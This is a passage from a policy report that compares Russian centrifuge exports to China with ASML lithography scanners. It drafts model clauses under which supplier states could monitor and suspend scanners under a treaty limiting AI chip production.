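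A shutdown channel would also be an obvious target for hackers. Someone who gained control of it could stop the machines without an invasion, or threaten to stop them unless paid. Requiring several governments to approve each command would reduce the risk of political misuse, but would not stop an attacker who could bypass the approval system. Recipients would be right to ask for independent security tests before accepting such a channel, but the maker might be reluctant to let outsiders examine it.

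For most treaty violations, refusing to supply parts therefore seems the better first response. Remote shutdown makes more sense when someone has seized the machines and the lawful owner agrees to it, as in the Taiwanese scenario.

### Stopping a machine and detecting misuse

A government that can stop a scanner still needs a way to know when it should. A factory can keep its scanners connected and pay for service on time while printing chips that a treaty forbids, and data from the machines would not identify the buyers. According to the Bangkok Post's version of the Bloomberg report, the company says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data.

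The dispute over an EUV machine in China shows how a supplier government may respond when it has only an accusation. In a July 2026 letter, Sjoerdsma (2026), *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the authorities act when there is reason for enforcement, and that there was none at the time. He did not disclose in the letter whether the United States had shared any evidence. He agreed that unproven allegations should not steer Dutch export controls.

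Visiting engineers could provide some of the missing evidence. They might notice that a scanner had been moved, or that a factory had ordered more replacement parts than its declared output required. But a chipmaker would be less willing to admit repair engineers if it thought they were also inspectors. It might train its own staff instead, which would also weaken the supplier's control over the machines.

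Suspending service would also reduce what the supplier state knows about the factory, just as it is trying to find out whether the violation has stopped. ASML's engineers would leave, and the owner might disconnect the machines from ASML's network. The state would therefore need inspectors whose right of entry did not depend on the service contract.

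## Judging whether the recipient is copying the machine

A threat to withdraw parts or service is much less effective once the recipient can build its own machines. China reached that point with centrifuges. Its first Russian-supplied plant opened in 1997, and by 2015 Chinese-made centrifuges had about twice the capacity of the Russian ones. It is harder to establish whether China copied the Russian machines, and a scanner supplier would face the same difficulty.

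### China's own centrifuges

A research institute in Tianjin led the design of the Chinese centrifuges. The institute belongs to CNNC, the company that runs China's enrichment plants, and according to Zhang it produced its first centrifuge in 2002. The work sped up after 2004, when China committed to expanding nuclear power. In June 2007 CNNC began building a demonstration plant beside the Russian-supplied one at Lanzhou. The demonstration plant started up in July 2010 with a capacity of about 0.5 million SWU a year.

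CNNC may have opened a plant with Chinese machines even earlier. Zhang found a smaller building on satellite images near Emeishan, in Sichuan province, with a large roof and cooling towers like those of a centrifuge plant. He thinks it most likely has a military or dual use because it stands on an isolated site with its own road. Zhang (2026) estimates its capacity at 0.25 million SWU a year and says it began operating in 2007.

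The table shows how fast capacity grew after that. It combines Zhang's estimate for 2015 with those in *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* (Zhang 2023) and in his posts of September 2026. The last column subtracts the 1.5 million SWU that Russia supplied.

| Date | Civilian plants (million SWU a year) | Chinese machines only |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| End of 2023 | 11 | 9.5 |
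| 2027, if the newest plants are running | about 16 | about 14.5 |

Three new plants, at Lanzhou, Hanzhong and Emeishan, account for the last increase. CNNC finished their main buildings between December 2025 and April 2026, and Zhang expects the plants to start as early as late 2026.

China does not publish its enrichment capacity (Zhang 2025, *China's Uranium Enrichment*), so all these figures are outside estimates. The World Nuclear Association's figure of about 9 million SWU is lower. Zhang's total for 2015 was about twice the association's figure for 2014, partly because earlier estimates had missed the large plant at Emeishan.

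CNNC paused construction at Lanzhou and Emeishan for several years from about 2015. NPEC's *How much nuclear weapons material might China make* also describes a slowdown in expansion from 2016. Technical failure seems unlikely to be the reason, because CNNC began running a second generation of its own centrifuges at Hanzhong in 2017.

CNNC says it developed the newer centrifuges independently and owns their intellectual property, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China adds new enrichment facility at the Hanzhong plant*. This claim is weak evidence of their origin, because China had promised Russia not to reproduce Russian centrifuges without permission, and CNNC would have had reason to say the same about a copy.

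### What the buildings show about the machines

CNNC's experts told Zhang that their centrifuges do more work than the Russian ones in the first three phases. Some Western analysts doubted it. Nobody outside could measure a Chinese centrifuge, so Zhang compared the plants' capacity with the floor area of their enrichment halls. For the two neighbouring plants at Lanzhou, the calculation is:

Russian machines: 500,000 SWU ÷ 25,600 m² = about 20 SWU per square metre

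Chinese machines: 500,000 SWU ÷ 18,750 m² = about 27 SWU per square metre

He did the same for the other plants.

| Plant | Centrifuges | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Floor area (m²) | SWU per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanzhong, phase I | Russian, sixth generation | 0.2 | 8,800 | 23 |
| Hanzhong, phase II | Russian, sixth generation | 0.3 | 16,500 | 18 |
| Lanzhou, phase III | Russian, sixth generation | 0.5 | 25,600 | 20 |
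| Hanzhong, phase IV | Russian, seventh and eighth generation | 0.5 | 16,200 | 31 |
| Lanzhou, demonstration plant | Chinese | 0.5 | 18,750 | 27 |
| Lanzhou, third plant | Chinese | 0.5 | 18,750 | 27 |
| Lanzhou, fourth plant | Chinese | 1.2 | 43,200 | 28 |
| Hanzhong, northern plant | Chinese | 1.2 | 18,000 | 33, after halving for double-height stacks |
| Emeishan, first plant | Chinese | 0.8 | 29,700 | 27 |

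The Chinese plants average about 28 SWU per square metre, 40 percent more than the first three Russian-supplied phases, which average about 20. A sixth-generation Russian centrifuge produces about 2.5 SWU a year, so at the same ratio a Chinese one would produce about 3.5. Zhang concludes that the Chinese machine may be approaching Russia's eighth generation, but 3.5 is closer to the estimate for the seventh generation (3.2 SWU) than for the eighth (4.2 SWU).

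The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Both kinds of plant stack their centrifuges three layers high, except the northern plant at Hanzhong, which has twice as many layers. If the other Chinese plants had four layers, each layer would produce 7 SWU per square metre against 6.7 in the Russian-supplied plants, and the advantage would shrink to 5 percent.
- Capacity is proportional to floor area. This would be wrong if CNNC had simply placed its machines closer together or left less room for aisles.
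- The capacity figures are correct and do not themselves come from the floor area.

The last assumption fails for several of the Chinese plants. Zhang's notes show that he estimated the capacity of Lanzhou's third plant from its roof, which is the same size as the demonstration plant's. He then used the third plant to estimate the first one at Emeishan. His estimates for these plants come to about 27 SWU per square metre because he assumed they resemble the demonstration plant, so they do not confirm its figure. Conversations with Chinese experts gave some independent support to his estimates for Lanzhou and Hanzhong.

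The comparison therefore depends mainly on the demonstration plant, whose advantage over the first three phases is about 36 percent. But plants with the same generation of Russian machine range from 18 to 23 SWU per square metre, a spread of about 25 percent that must come from something other than the centrifuges. The Chinese machines are probably better than the sixth generation, but by how much is very uncertain.

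The fourth Russian phase is a useful check on the method. Its halls produce about 50 percent more per square metre than those of the first three phases, which is consistent with the 28 to 68 percent increase expected from the newer machines there. Analysts can therefore use floor area to detect a large improvement in the machines, at least when they know the capacity from another source.

A machine that outperforms the Russian original by a third cannot be an exact replica, but it could be an improved copy. The newer Russian machines at Hanzhong were not the model for it, because Russia shipped them in 2009, two years after CNNC began building its demonstration plant.

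### Whether the Russian machines made the difference

Zhang thinks the Chinese centrifuge is probably based on Russian technology. CNNC began what he calls the localization of the imported technology as the Russian plants arrived, and it had its own centrifuge five years after the first of them opened. In the mid-1980s, CNNC had built a pilot plant at Hanzhong that did not work well, and it bought Russian machines as a replacement.

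The type of machine also seems to have changed. The pilot plant apparently used supercritical centrifuges, whose long rotors spin faster than the speed at which they first bend and vibrate. Russia's machines were subcritical up to the eighth generation, with short rotors that stay below that speed. Chinese experts told Zhang that CNNC stacks its centrifuges in layers, as Russia does, which suggests that CNNC switched to short machines. CNNC could have learned the advantages of this design without opening a centrifuge, by running a Russian plant.

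But China had been working on centrifuges since 1958 and had stepped up the work from the late 1970s. Khan reportedly gave it Urenco technology and helped build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in the early 1980s, though Zhang cannot tell whether he contributed much to the pilot plant. By the time the Russian machines arrived, China had engineers with decades of experience, and after 2004 it had a large nuclear programme to pay for their work. They might have succeeded without the imports, though it would have taken them longer.

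There is no public evidence that Chinese engineers took a Russian centrifuge apart, although they had hundreds of thousands within reach. The imports probably helped China develop its own centrifuges sooner, but the evidence does not show whether this was through copying, training or daily experience running a plant. Black-box supply would have prevented only the copying, since operators must have the training and experience.

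Russia's own conduct is ambiguous. The ban on unauthorised reproduction in the 2007 protocol suggests that Russia was worried about copying, but it still agreed to supply the fourth phase five months after CNNC had begun its demonstration plant.

### Basic machines and competitive ones

If most states could build centrifuges unaided, a supplier would gain little by hiding its design. Kemp, who wrote the 2008 paper on centrifuges with Wood and Glaser, argued in 2014 that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls can restrict. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. He also considered a hidden centrifuge programme enormously difficult to detect. He concluded that controls on technology would not be enough and that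 governments might have to concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons.

A basic centrifuge is far less productive than the machines that suppliers sell. The one the engineer Gernot Zippe built at the University of Virginia around 1960 produced about 0.43 SWU a year. A state would need about 23,000 such machines to make the 10,000 SWU for one of Holdren's simple bombs in a year, compared with 4,000 of Russia's sixth-generation machines. A determined government could afford a project of that size. A commercial plant of 500,000 SWU would need well over a million of Zippe's machines and could hardly compete on price.

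China's experience fits this distinction. After three decades of research, it still chose to import machines for its power programme because its own were not good enough. Libya failed even with Khan's drawings and parts, which suggests that a state with little industry will find even simpler machines difficult to build.

Black-box supply is therefore better at protecting the supplier's industrial lead than at stopping the recipient from building a bomb. A treaty on AI chips would depend on such a lead, because a few crude scanners could not supply a large AI programme. But a government with enough money might accept poor yields and high costs, so a copied scanner could matter long before it was good enough to sell.

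### Chinese scanners in late 2026

Since Chinese factories already make AI chips with immersion DUV scanners, a Chinese-made immersion scanner would affect a treaty well before a Chinese-made EUV scanner would. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) separates the machines that China manufactures in quantity from its prototypes. The table also uses two later reports, TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) and Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026).

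| Project | Stage | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE's dry DUV scanner, for 90-nanometre chips | In mass production by May 2025 | Too coarse for advanced chips |
| SMEE's immersion scanner, for 28-nanometre chips | Announced in 2023; in final tests with customers, according to the company | Use in production |
| Immersion scanner from Aishengna and Yuliangsheng | First machines on trial in chip factories | Published speed, accuracy and yield |
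| EUV prototype in Shenzhen | Produces EUV light | An exposed wafer; better optics |
| Langdao Silex's EUV light source | Prototype of one component, with an output of 15 watts | Far more power; long-term stability |

SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) is China's oldest scanner maker. Yuliangsheng is a start-up affiliated with a Huawei-backed toolmaker, and Aishengna is a state-owned company that took over teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

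In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a Chinese company had started making immersion scanners. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the company as Aishengna. It planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five.

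TrendForce cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng would make 12 machines by the end of 2026. These are probably not additional machines, because Aishengna has absorbed Yuliangsheng's team and the two companies share an address.

The term "mass production" overstates either number. ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, so five would be less than 4 percent of its output. If Aishengna made all 20 machines in 2027, they would add less than 7 percent to the 300 or more ASML scanners thought to be running in China. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase told clients that a handful of machines does not prove a toolmaker can support large-scale manufacturing, which depends on yield, speed and reliability over thousands of runs.

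The new machine's performance is also unknown. ASML's best immersion scanners process 330 wafers an hour and align one layer with another to within 2.5 nanometres. Aishengna has published neither figure. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's version with an ASML model from 2008. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been testing it since 2025 and hoped to use it in production from 2027. In September 2026 engineers were still trying it on simpler chips, and SMIC still relied on ASML.

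A Chinese EUV scanner is much further away. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made working chips. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the project still could not show an exposed wafer. In October, a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

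The power of the light source is a rough measure of how far Chinese developers are behind ASML, whose production machines generate about 600 watts of EUV light. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts. In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a source that produces 15 watts, one-fortieth of ASML's output. The company claims that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese.

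China may also make announcements like this one to persuade the United States that its export restrictions are pointless, according to Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). He had not yet heard of any mass production with a DUV machine that China announced a few years ago. A supplier should therefore give more weight to chips a factory has sold than to a prototype or a production target.

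### How long China may need

Forecasts vary widely because they refer to different milestones. The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history as a starting point to estimate when Chinese factories will use domestic machines on a large commercial scale. They suggest the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV.

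The two dates for EUV are compatible. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but factories did not begin commercial production with them until 2019. If China made its first working chips in 2030 and then took half as long as ASML did to reach commercial production, it would get there in about 2037.

The forecast for immersion DUV looks less secure because Low and colleagues published it a month before the news about Aishengna. If the company delivers 20 machines in 2027 and factories use them for 7-nanometre chips, the forecast date of the mid-2030s will prove too late. So far only a few machines are on trial, which is consistent with the forecast. Chinese rules also require new factory capacity to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment, so Aishengna should find customers even if its scanners are mediocre.

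### Dismantled machines and former ASML employees

The evidence of reverse engineering is much better for scanners than for centrifuges. Two people told Reuters that former ASML engineers built the Shenzhen prototype by studying the company's EUV machines. The project got parts from older ASML equipment and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies to hide the buyer.

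About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera films each desk to record the steps, and graduates who reassemble a component receive a bonus. The recordings would give the project an assembly manual that ASML never supplied.

The former employees seem to have mattered more than the parts. Reuters' sources thought the work would have been nearly impossible without them. Recruiters favoured Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, and the laboratory gave at least some of them identity cards with false names. China has offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses that start at $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

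The account of the laboratory depends on anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government responded to it. But patent filings, government recruitment policies and auction listings support parts of it. The account is also compatible with ASML's statement that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, because the project could have bought individual parts from other companies.

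Legal action against former employees has had little effect. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support, according to court documents. European privacy law also limits how much ASML can monitor its former employees.

The immersion machines seem to depend on foreign parts as well. TrendForce reports that Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss projection lenses, though Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The sources suggested that the lenses may have come from China's second-hand market. If so, a new Chinese scanner may contain a lens from an old ASML machine, and production cannot grow much beyond the supply of used lenses until a Chinese company can make new ones. Huawei's investment arm has put money into the lens maker Fujian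 Zhiqi Photonics to solve this problem.

Japanese parts are another constraint. According to Tom's Hardware, the makers still import many critical components from Japan, and delays there have limited production in 2026 to about five machines. Governments could therefore slow the programme with controls on components, even after China has learned to assemble a complete scanner.

### Why a scanner is harder to copy

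An EUV scanner contains more than 100,000 components, according to Low and colleagues. A Russian centrifuge is small and simple by comparison, and a plant uses many thousands of identical ones.

A faulty part can also do more harm to a scanner than a faulty centrifuge does to an enrichment plant. If one centrifuge in a thousand is faulty, the plant loses about 0.1 percent of its output. Suppose a scanner has 1,000 critical parts, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working. The chance that they all work is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who can copy most of a scanner's parts may still have no useful machine.

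ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, including some, like Zeiss, that no other company can match. Anyone copying its scanners has to reproduce the suppliers' knowledge or find a way to buy their products. ETC, by contrast, develops and makes its centrifuges itself. CNNC's institute in Tianjin could likewise concentrate on one small machine, with help from universities and other parts of CNNC.

**Precision.** A centrifuge is hard to make because the designer has to get one fast rotor to run smoothly and the manufacturer then has to reproduce it. A scanner is hard to make because its stage, optics, light source and software have to work together to within a few nanometres on every exposure. Gilli and colleagues describe thousands of interdependent processes, some with tolerances smaller than an atom.

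Gilli and colleagues expect someone with access to an EUV machine to learn about its components and some of its design choices. They do not think access can transfer ASML's experience of integrating the whole system, its relationships with suppliers or its ability to maintain the machine. The argument is even stronger for salvaged parts.

A copied scanner also takes longer to test than a copied centrifuge. An engineer can spin a single centrifuge in a workshop and measure the result, but a scanner maker needs a chip factory to run thousands of wafers, find the faults and wait for corrections. China has willing factories, and Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that it can follow a technology that already works commercially. ASML spent almost two decades without knowing whether its approach would succeed.

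Scanners are hard to copy, which gives a supplier more time than Russia had but also makes engineers more valuable targets. Retired staff are a more important source of knowledge than the machines, so sealing the machines would not be enough if the supplier neglected those staff.

### Signs of copying

A supplier can look for several signs. None of them is conclusive alone, and each has possible innocent explanations.

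- **Approaches to staff.** Two ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had contacted them since at least 2020, about five years before the prototype was complete. This is probably the earliest warning. But companies recruit from one another all the time, and an engineer who accepts may not report the offer.
- **Parts in the wrong place.** Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, notes that the Zeiss lenses in the leading Chinese DUV machine are sold only to ASML. If Zeiss or ASML could read a serial number, they might trace the lens to a particular scanner and its last known owner. A part from a legally resold machine would not prove a broken promise.
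- **Unusual orders for spares.** A factory that orders more parts than its scanners should need may be studying them or passing them on. It may also be stockpiling because it expects new export controls.
- **Machines that disappear or go offline.** ASML should notice if an EUV scanner stops transmitting, but auctions in China were still selling its older equipment in October 2025.
- **Patents and job advertisements.** An institute in Changchun that worked on the prototype's optics openly offered lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries in 2025. Such publications show which problem a team is working on, though they may come from legitimate research.
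- **Purchases from the same specialist suppliers.** New customers for unusual mirrors, lasers or rotor materials may be building a rival machine. Intermediary companies can hide who they are.
- **Rival machines in customers' factories.** The supplier's service engineers may see a domestic scanner on trial next to their own. By then the rival has a complete machine.
- **New buildings.** Satellite images revealed CNNC's latest plants before they started. This works for centrifuges because a plant needs large halls and cooling towers. A scanner workshop has no such distinctive shape, and the buildings appear only after the copier has mastered the design.

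These signs mostly show that the recipient is developing a machine, which it may be entitled to do. To show copying, the supplier needs evidence that the design came from the supplier's machine. For a scanner, this could be a traced part, a former employee's testimony or software that contains the supplier's code. For a centrifuge, someone would probably have to open the recipient's machine and compare its rotor, bearings and materials with the original. Russia's right to visit the centrifuges it supplied does not clearly extend to the Chinese-built ones in the next building.

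Secrecy can delay the discovery of copying by years. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has no website, and the press did not identify it as a scanner maker until July 2026. The Shenzhen prototype ran for most of 2025 before Reuters reported it. In both cases, a supplier that waited for public evidence would have learned of the project only after engineers had built a machine.

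## Drafting supplier-state rights for a treaty that limits AI chip production

A supplier state could write its rights over scanners into an AI treaty, but the published proposals do not suggest this. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found export controls on chipmaking equipment in only two. Three others include inspections of chip factories. None of the measures they list gives a scanner maker's government any rights after delivery.

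### Scanners in current treaty proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), one of the two proposals with equipment controls, would create an international register of critical chipmaking tools. The proposed register would list EUV scanners, Zeiss optics and lasers from Cymer, which ASML owns. It does not name DUV scanners but is open to additions. Companies would declare each transfer, and an international body could deny violators future equipment. This body, rather than the Netherlands or Japan, would hold the rights.

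The other proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Under the proposed treaty, an executive council would have to approve every transfer of equipment for making AI chips. Its only members at first would be the United States and China. The council could invite other states to its discussions and might later admit some with "specific leverage over AI development". Unless the Netherlands was admitted, the Dutch government would have to carry out decisions about ASML's machines without a vote on them.

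Two of MIRI's definitions would work poorly for scanners. Members could freely trade equipment for making advanced chips that are not AI chips, but the same immersion scanner can print both kinds, so a buyer could say it wanted the machine for phone processors. The council could order a violator to give up "AI hardware", but MIRI defines this as hardware for training and running AI, which does not include scanners. The council could still choose a remedy that MIRI does not list.

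A Dutch newspaper article by Kritika Maheshwari and survey co-author Otto Barten comes closer to using the supplier's position. They argued that ASML should sell its best scanners only to organisations that develop AI safely, peacefully and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Their proposal would restrict who may buy a scanner but does not cover what the supplier state may do after the sale. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, replied that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI.

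Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares limits on lithography with limits on enrichment technology. He calls the parallel suggestive but imperfect and does not turn it into treaty terms. The model clauses below are therefore this report's own analysis of what a drafter could adapt from the centrifuge agreements. They are written for a treaty that permits some AI chips, limits their production and has an international inspectorate.

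### Eight model clauses

> 1\. The supplier state is the state where the scanner's maker has its head office. States whose companies provide the optics or light source join it on a suppliers' committee.

ASML ships all EUV scanners and 90 percent of immersion DUV scanners, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The Netherlands would therefore be the supplier state for most new machines, and Japan for Nikon's. A rule based on final assembly would be harder to apply, because ASML does manufacturing work in five countries, some of them large recipients.

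Germany would join the committee because of Zeiss, and the United States because of Cymer. The supplier state could handle routine requests alone. The committee could decide on long suspensions by majority vote, to avoid the vetoes that the Treaty of Cardiff allows.

The United States would also have to stop applying its own export rules to machines covered by the treaty. Otherwise a recipient could satisfy the committee and still lose access to spare parts. This would be a large concession. The Netherlands recently joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains, but *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Dutch and American governments still disagree about the MATCH Act.

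The committee's rules would have to be public, because a recipient cannot comply with conditions it has not seen. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands did not disclose the details of their 2023 agreement to restrict exports of chipmaking tools, as Pan noted in *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China*, but secrecy can work for an agreement to refuse sales.

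> 2\. The recipient state shall ensure that factories use the scanner only for chips that the treaty permits. Any AI chip made with the scanner may go only to a registered data centre.

The second sentence extends the promise to the product, as the Treaty of Washington does for enriched uranium. Chips are more complicated because an advanced chip may need 40 critical exposures, which a factory could divide among Dutch, Japanese and Chinese machines. Under this clause, the promise covers a chip if even one exposure is made on a foreign scanner. A threshold of half the exposures would be less intrusive, but a factory could avoid it by moving a few steps to other machines.

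A rule equivalent to the Treaty of Washington's rule on plutonium would cover AI models that developers train on the chips. A drafter should probably leave that to the chip treaty's rules on training, since data-centre inspectors are better placed to check it.

The dispute over tritium is a good reason to avoid the word "peaceful". An annex could define AI chips by processing speed and memory instead. MIRI acknowledges that no clear boundary separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the inspectorate would have to update the thresholds regularly.

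> 3\. The recipient state shall register the location and serial numbers of each scanner and its main modules. It shall give 14 days' notice before anyone moves, sells, dismantles or scraps them. The supplier state may object within that time.

MIRI suggests the same notice period for moving AI chips. The clause also covers sales within a country. If the supplier state does not reply within 14 days, the move can go ahead, so that state cannot block ordinary business by ignoring requests.

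The main modules would include the projection lens, the light source and the stage that carries the wafer. Each needs its own entry because Chinese developers have reportedly built new machines with parts from old ones. MIRI would count a broken AI chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and would forbid unauthorised salvage; the same rules would suit used lenses.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest marking parts with barcodes or radio tags. An owner could remove a tag, but a seal that breaks visibly would at least show that it was removed. Ansari recommends this standard for AI chips, and it should be easier to meet for a scanner because inspectors can walk around it.

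> 4\. Each month, the maker shall send the inspectorate the scanner's connection status, its exposure count and a list of replaced parts. The maker shall not send exposure settings or chip designs.

ASML's standard terms do not allow it to use customers' data for this purpose, so the treaty would require new contracts. ASML (2026) describes its systems as generating terabytes of data, but the records could be short because inspectors would need only a few figures to compare a factory's scanners with its declared output.

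Suppose that a factory declares 10,000 wafers a month and that each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures:

10,000 × 40 = 400,000 exposures

If the scanners recorded 460,000 exposures, the factory has to explain the extra 60,000, which is enough for 1,500 more wafers. At 30 working AI chips per wafer, that could mean 45,000 undeclared chips a month. The factory could also have run many tests or repeated faulty exposures. These numbers are invented, but inspectors make a similar comparison at enrichment plants.

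> 5\. An operator that cannot account for a scanner or main module shall tell its government within 24 hours, and the government shall tell the inspectorate and the supplier state within another 36 hours. The maker shall report any unexplained loss of connection lasting more than 24 hours.

Two separate duties to report would prevent a dishonest operator from keeping the loss secret by saying nothing. There would be false alarms. If each of 300 scanners had one unexplained outage a year, the inspectorate would receive about six reports a week, which a small staff could probably resolve by telephone or camera. The supplier state should also have to report stolen designs, which the Treaty of Washington does not require of the Europeans.

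> 6\. If inspectors cannot confirm that a factory is complying, the supplier state may suspend parts, software and service to the factory for 30 days. A panel then decides whether to continue the suspension. If the violation lasts six months, the recipient state shall let the maker remove the scanner or one of its main modules.

Withdrawing service works slowly, so the first 30 days would be mostly a warning. Removing the projection lens would have a more certain effect, and a lens is easier to ship and store than a whole scanner. Removal would still require the host's cooperation. If the treaty required compensation for innocent owners, they would have less reason to resist.

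> 7\. As long as a recipient state complies, supplier states shall license the parts and service that its registered scanners need. They shall not withhold these parts or this service because of another dispute.

This promise gives the recipient a reason to accept the other clauses. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar exchange, under which only states with certified AI safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

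The ban on using parts as leverage in other disputes addresses a realistic fear. Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban* reports that the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has suggested responding to any Chinese restrictions on rare earths with tighter controls on older chipmaking tools.

> 8\. Clauses 2 to 7 continue to apply as long as the scanner or a main module remains in the recipient state, even if the treaty expires or the state withdraws.

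Unlike the survival clause in the Treaty of Washington, this one maintains the flow of information by requiring monthly records and reports of missing machines.

MIRI would go further and require a state that wanted to leave to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment. MIRI acknowledges that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms it could readily find in earlier treaties. A drafter could include both rules, so that a state that left and kept its scanners would still have to report on them.

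### Licence conditions, bilateral agreements and a treaty protocol

A government could put these clauses into its export licences, an agreement with one recipient state or a protocol to the AI treaty.

| | Licence conditions | Bilateral agreement | Treaty protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | The buyer | The recipient state | Every member state |
| Machines covered | New exports, and old machines that need licensed parts | Those the two governments list | All scanners above a set capability, whoever made them |
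| Who checks | The supplier state, if the buyer admits its officials | Whoever the agreement names | The inspectorate |
| Time needed | Months | Probably a year or more | Probably several years |
| Main weakness | The recipient's government has promised nothing | Another supplier may offer easier terms | Rival states must agree on the text |

The Dutch government could start with licence conditions, which would not need any other country's agreement. For example, it could require a chipmaker to register a scanner before it received a new laser. However, the conditions would seldom apply to factories inside the European Union and would not bind the recipient's government.

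A bilateral agreement would bind the government. The Netherlands and Japan would need to use the same text, or chipmakers could choose their immersion scanners partly by which country imposed fewer conditions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, may not be able to sign as an ordinary treaty member. MIRI cites Taiwan's acceptance of nuclear inspections, through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, as a useful precedent.

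Only a protocol would cover scanners that a country builds for itself, so it is the best instrument for a treaty on AI chips. It would also take the longest to negotiate. In the meantime, supplier states could use the same wording in licences and bilateral agreements, so that factories would start keeping the necessary records before the protocol was agreed.

### Old, second-hand and domestically built scanners

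**Machines sold before the treaty.** Chinese chipmakers bought their ASML scanners without promising to limit AI chips. A protocol could give every member 120 days to declare its scanners, the period MIRI allows for declaring large groups of AI chips. States should be able to declare machines without penalty, however they acquired them, because a complete list would be more useful than a few prosecutions.

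Inspectors could then compare the declarations with the makers' sales records. If ASML had records of 310 machines in a state that declared 302, inspectors would have eight serial numbers to ask about. Owners would have a reason to register, since only registered scanners would receive parts. That incentive would be weaker for a factory with a large stockpile of spare parts or its own repair staff.

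**Second-hand machines.** The obligations should pass to each new owner, and the seller should remain responsible until the buyer has registered. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) suggests using customs data to track important hardware, and gives the example of American officials who check some defence exports before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. These methods would help with sales between countries, but inspectors would have to rely on the register for sales within a country.

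The register would be easier to run if it left out older dry scanners, which are common and cannot print advanced chips. The drawback is that developers could still learn from these scanners or salvage some of their parts, but inspectors who had to track every one would have less time for the machines that matter most.

No foreign supplier has rights over a scanner that a Chinese company designs and makes in China. But if the scanner contained a Zeiss lens from a registered machine, the supplier state could ask how the lens got there.

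A protocol would have to treat China as a supplier state for these machines, with the same duties to register them and report their use. The inspectorate would check compliance, because otherwise China would be supervising itself. MIRI also proposes restricting research that improves AI chip manufacturing, which could slow the development of better scanners. China might see this restriction as a demand that it remain dependent on ASML.

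The protocol should define a scanner by what it can print rather than how it works. Chinese researchers are developing EUV light sources with solid-state lasers, whereas ASML uses carbon dioxide lasers, according to Asia Times. A definition based on ASML's design could miss a Chinese machine that did the same job.

Supplier-state rights will weaken as domestic scanner production grows. If China built 20 immersion scanners a year, it would take 15 years to match 300 imported ones. At 60 a year, it would take five. A drafter should therefore give the inspectorate its own right to enter every factory, so that inspections do not end when a factory stops buying from ASML.

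### A DUV scanner leaves a declared factory

Suppose a chipmaker has 12 immersion scanners from ASML at a declared factory. One weekend, its staff disconnect one, pack it into crates and send it to another site in the same country without telling anyone. The table compares what would happen under present practice and under the model clauses.

| Time | Present practice | Model clauses |
|---|---|---|
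| Two weeks before | The owner has no known treaty duty to announce the move | The recipient state has to give notice, so silence is already a breach |
| Day 1 | ASML may notice that the scanner has stopped sending data | The same |
| Day 2 | The owner can tell ASML that the machine is off for maintenance | ASML reports an unexplained loss of connection to the inspectorate, which contacts the recipient state |
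| Day 4 | No government need know | The recipient state has to acknowledge the inquiry |
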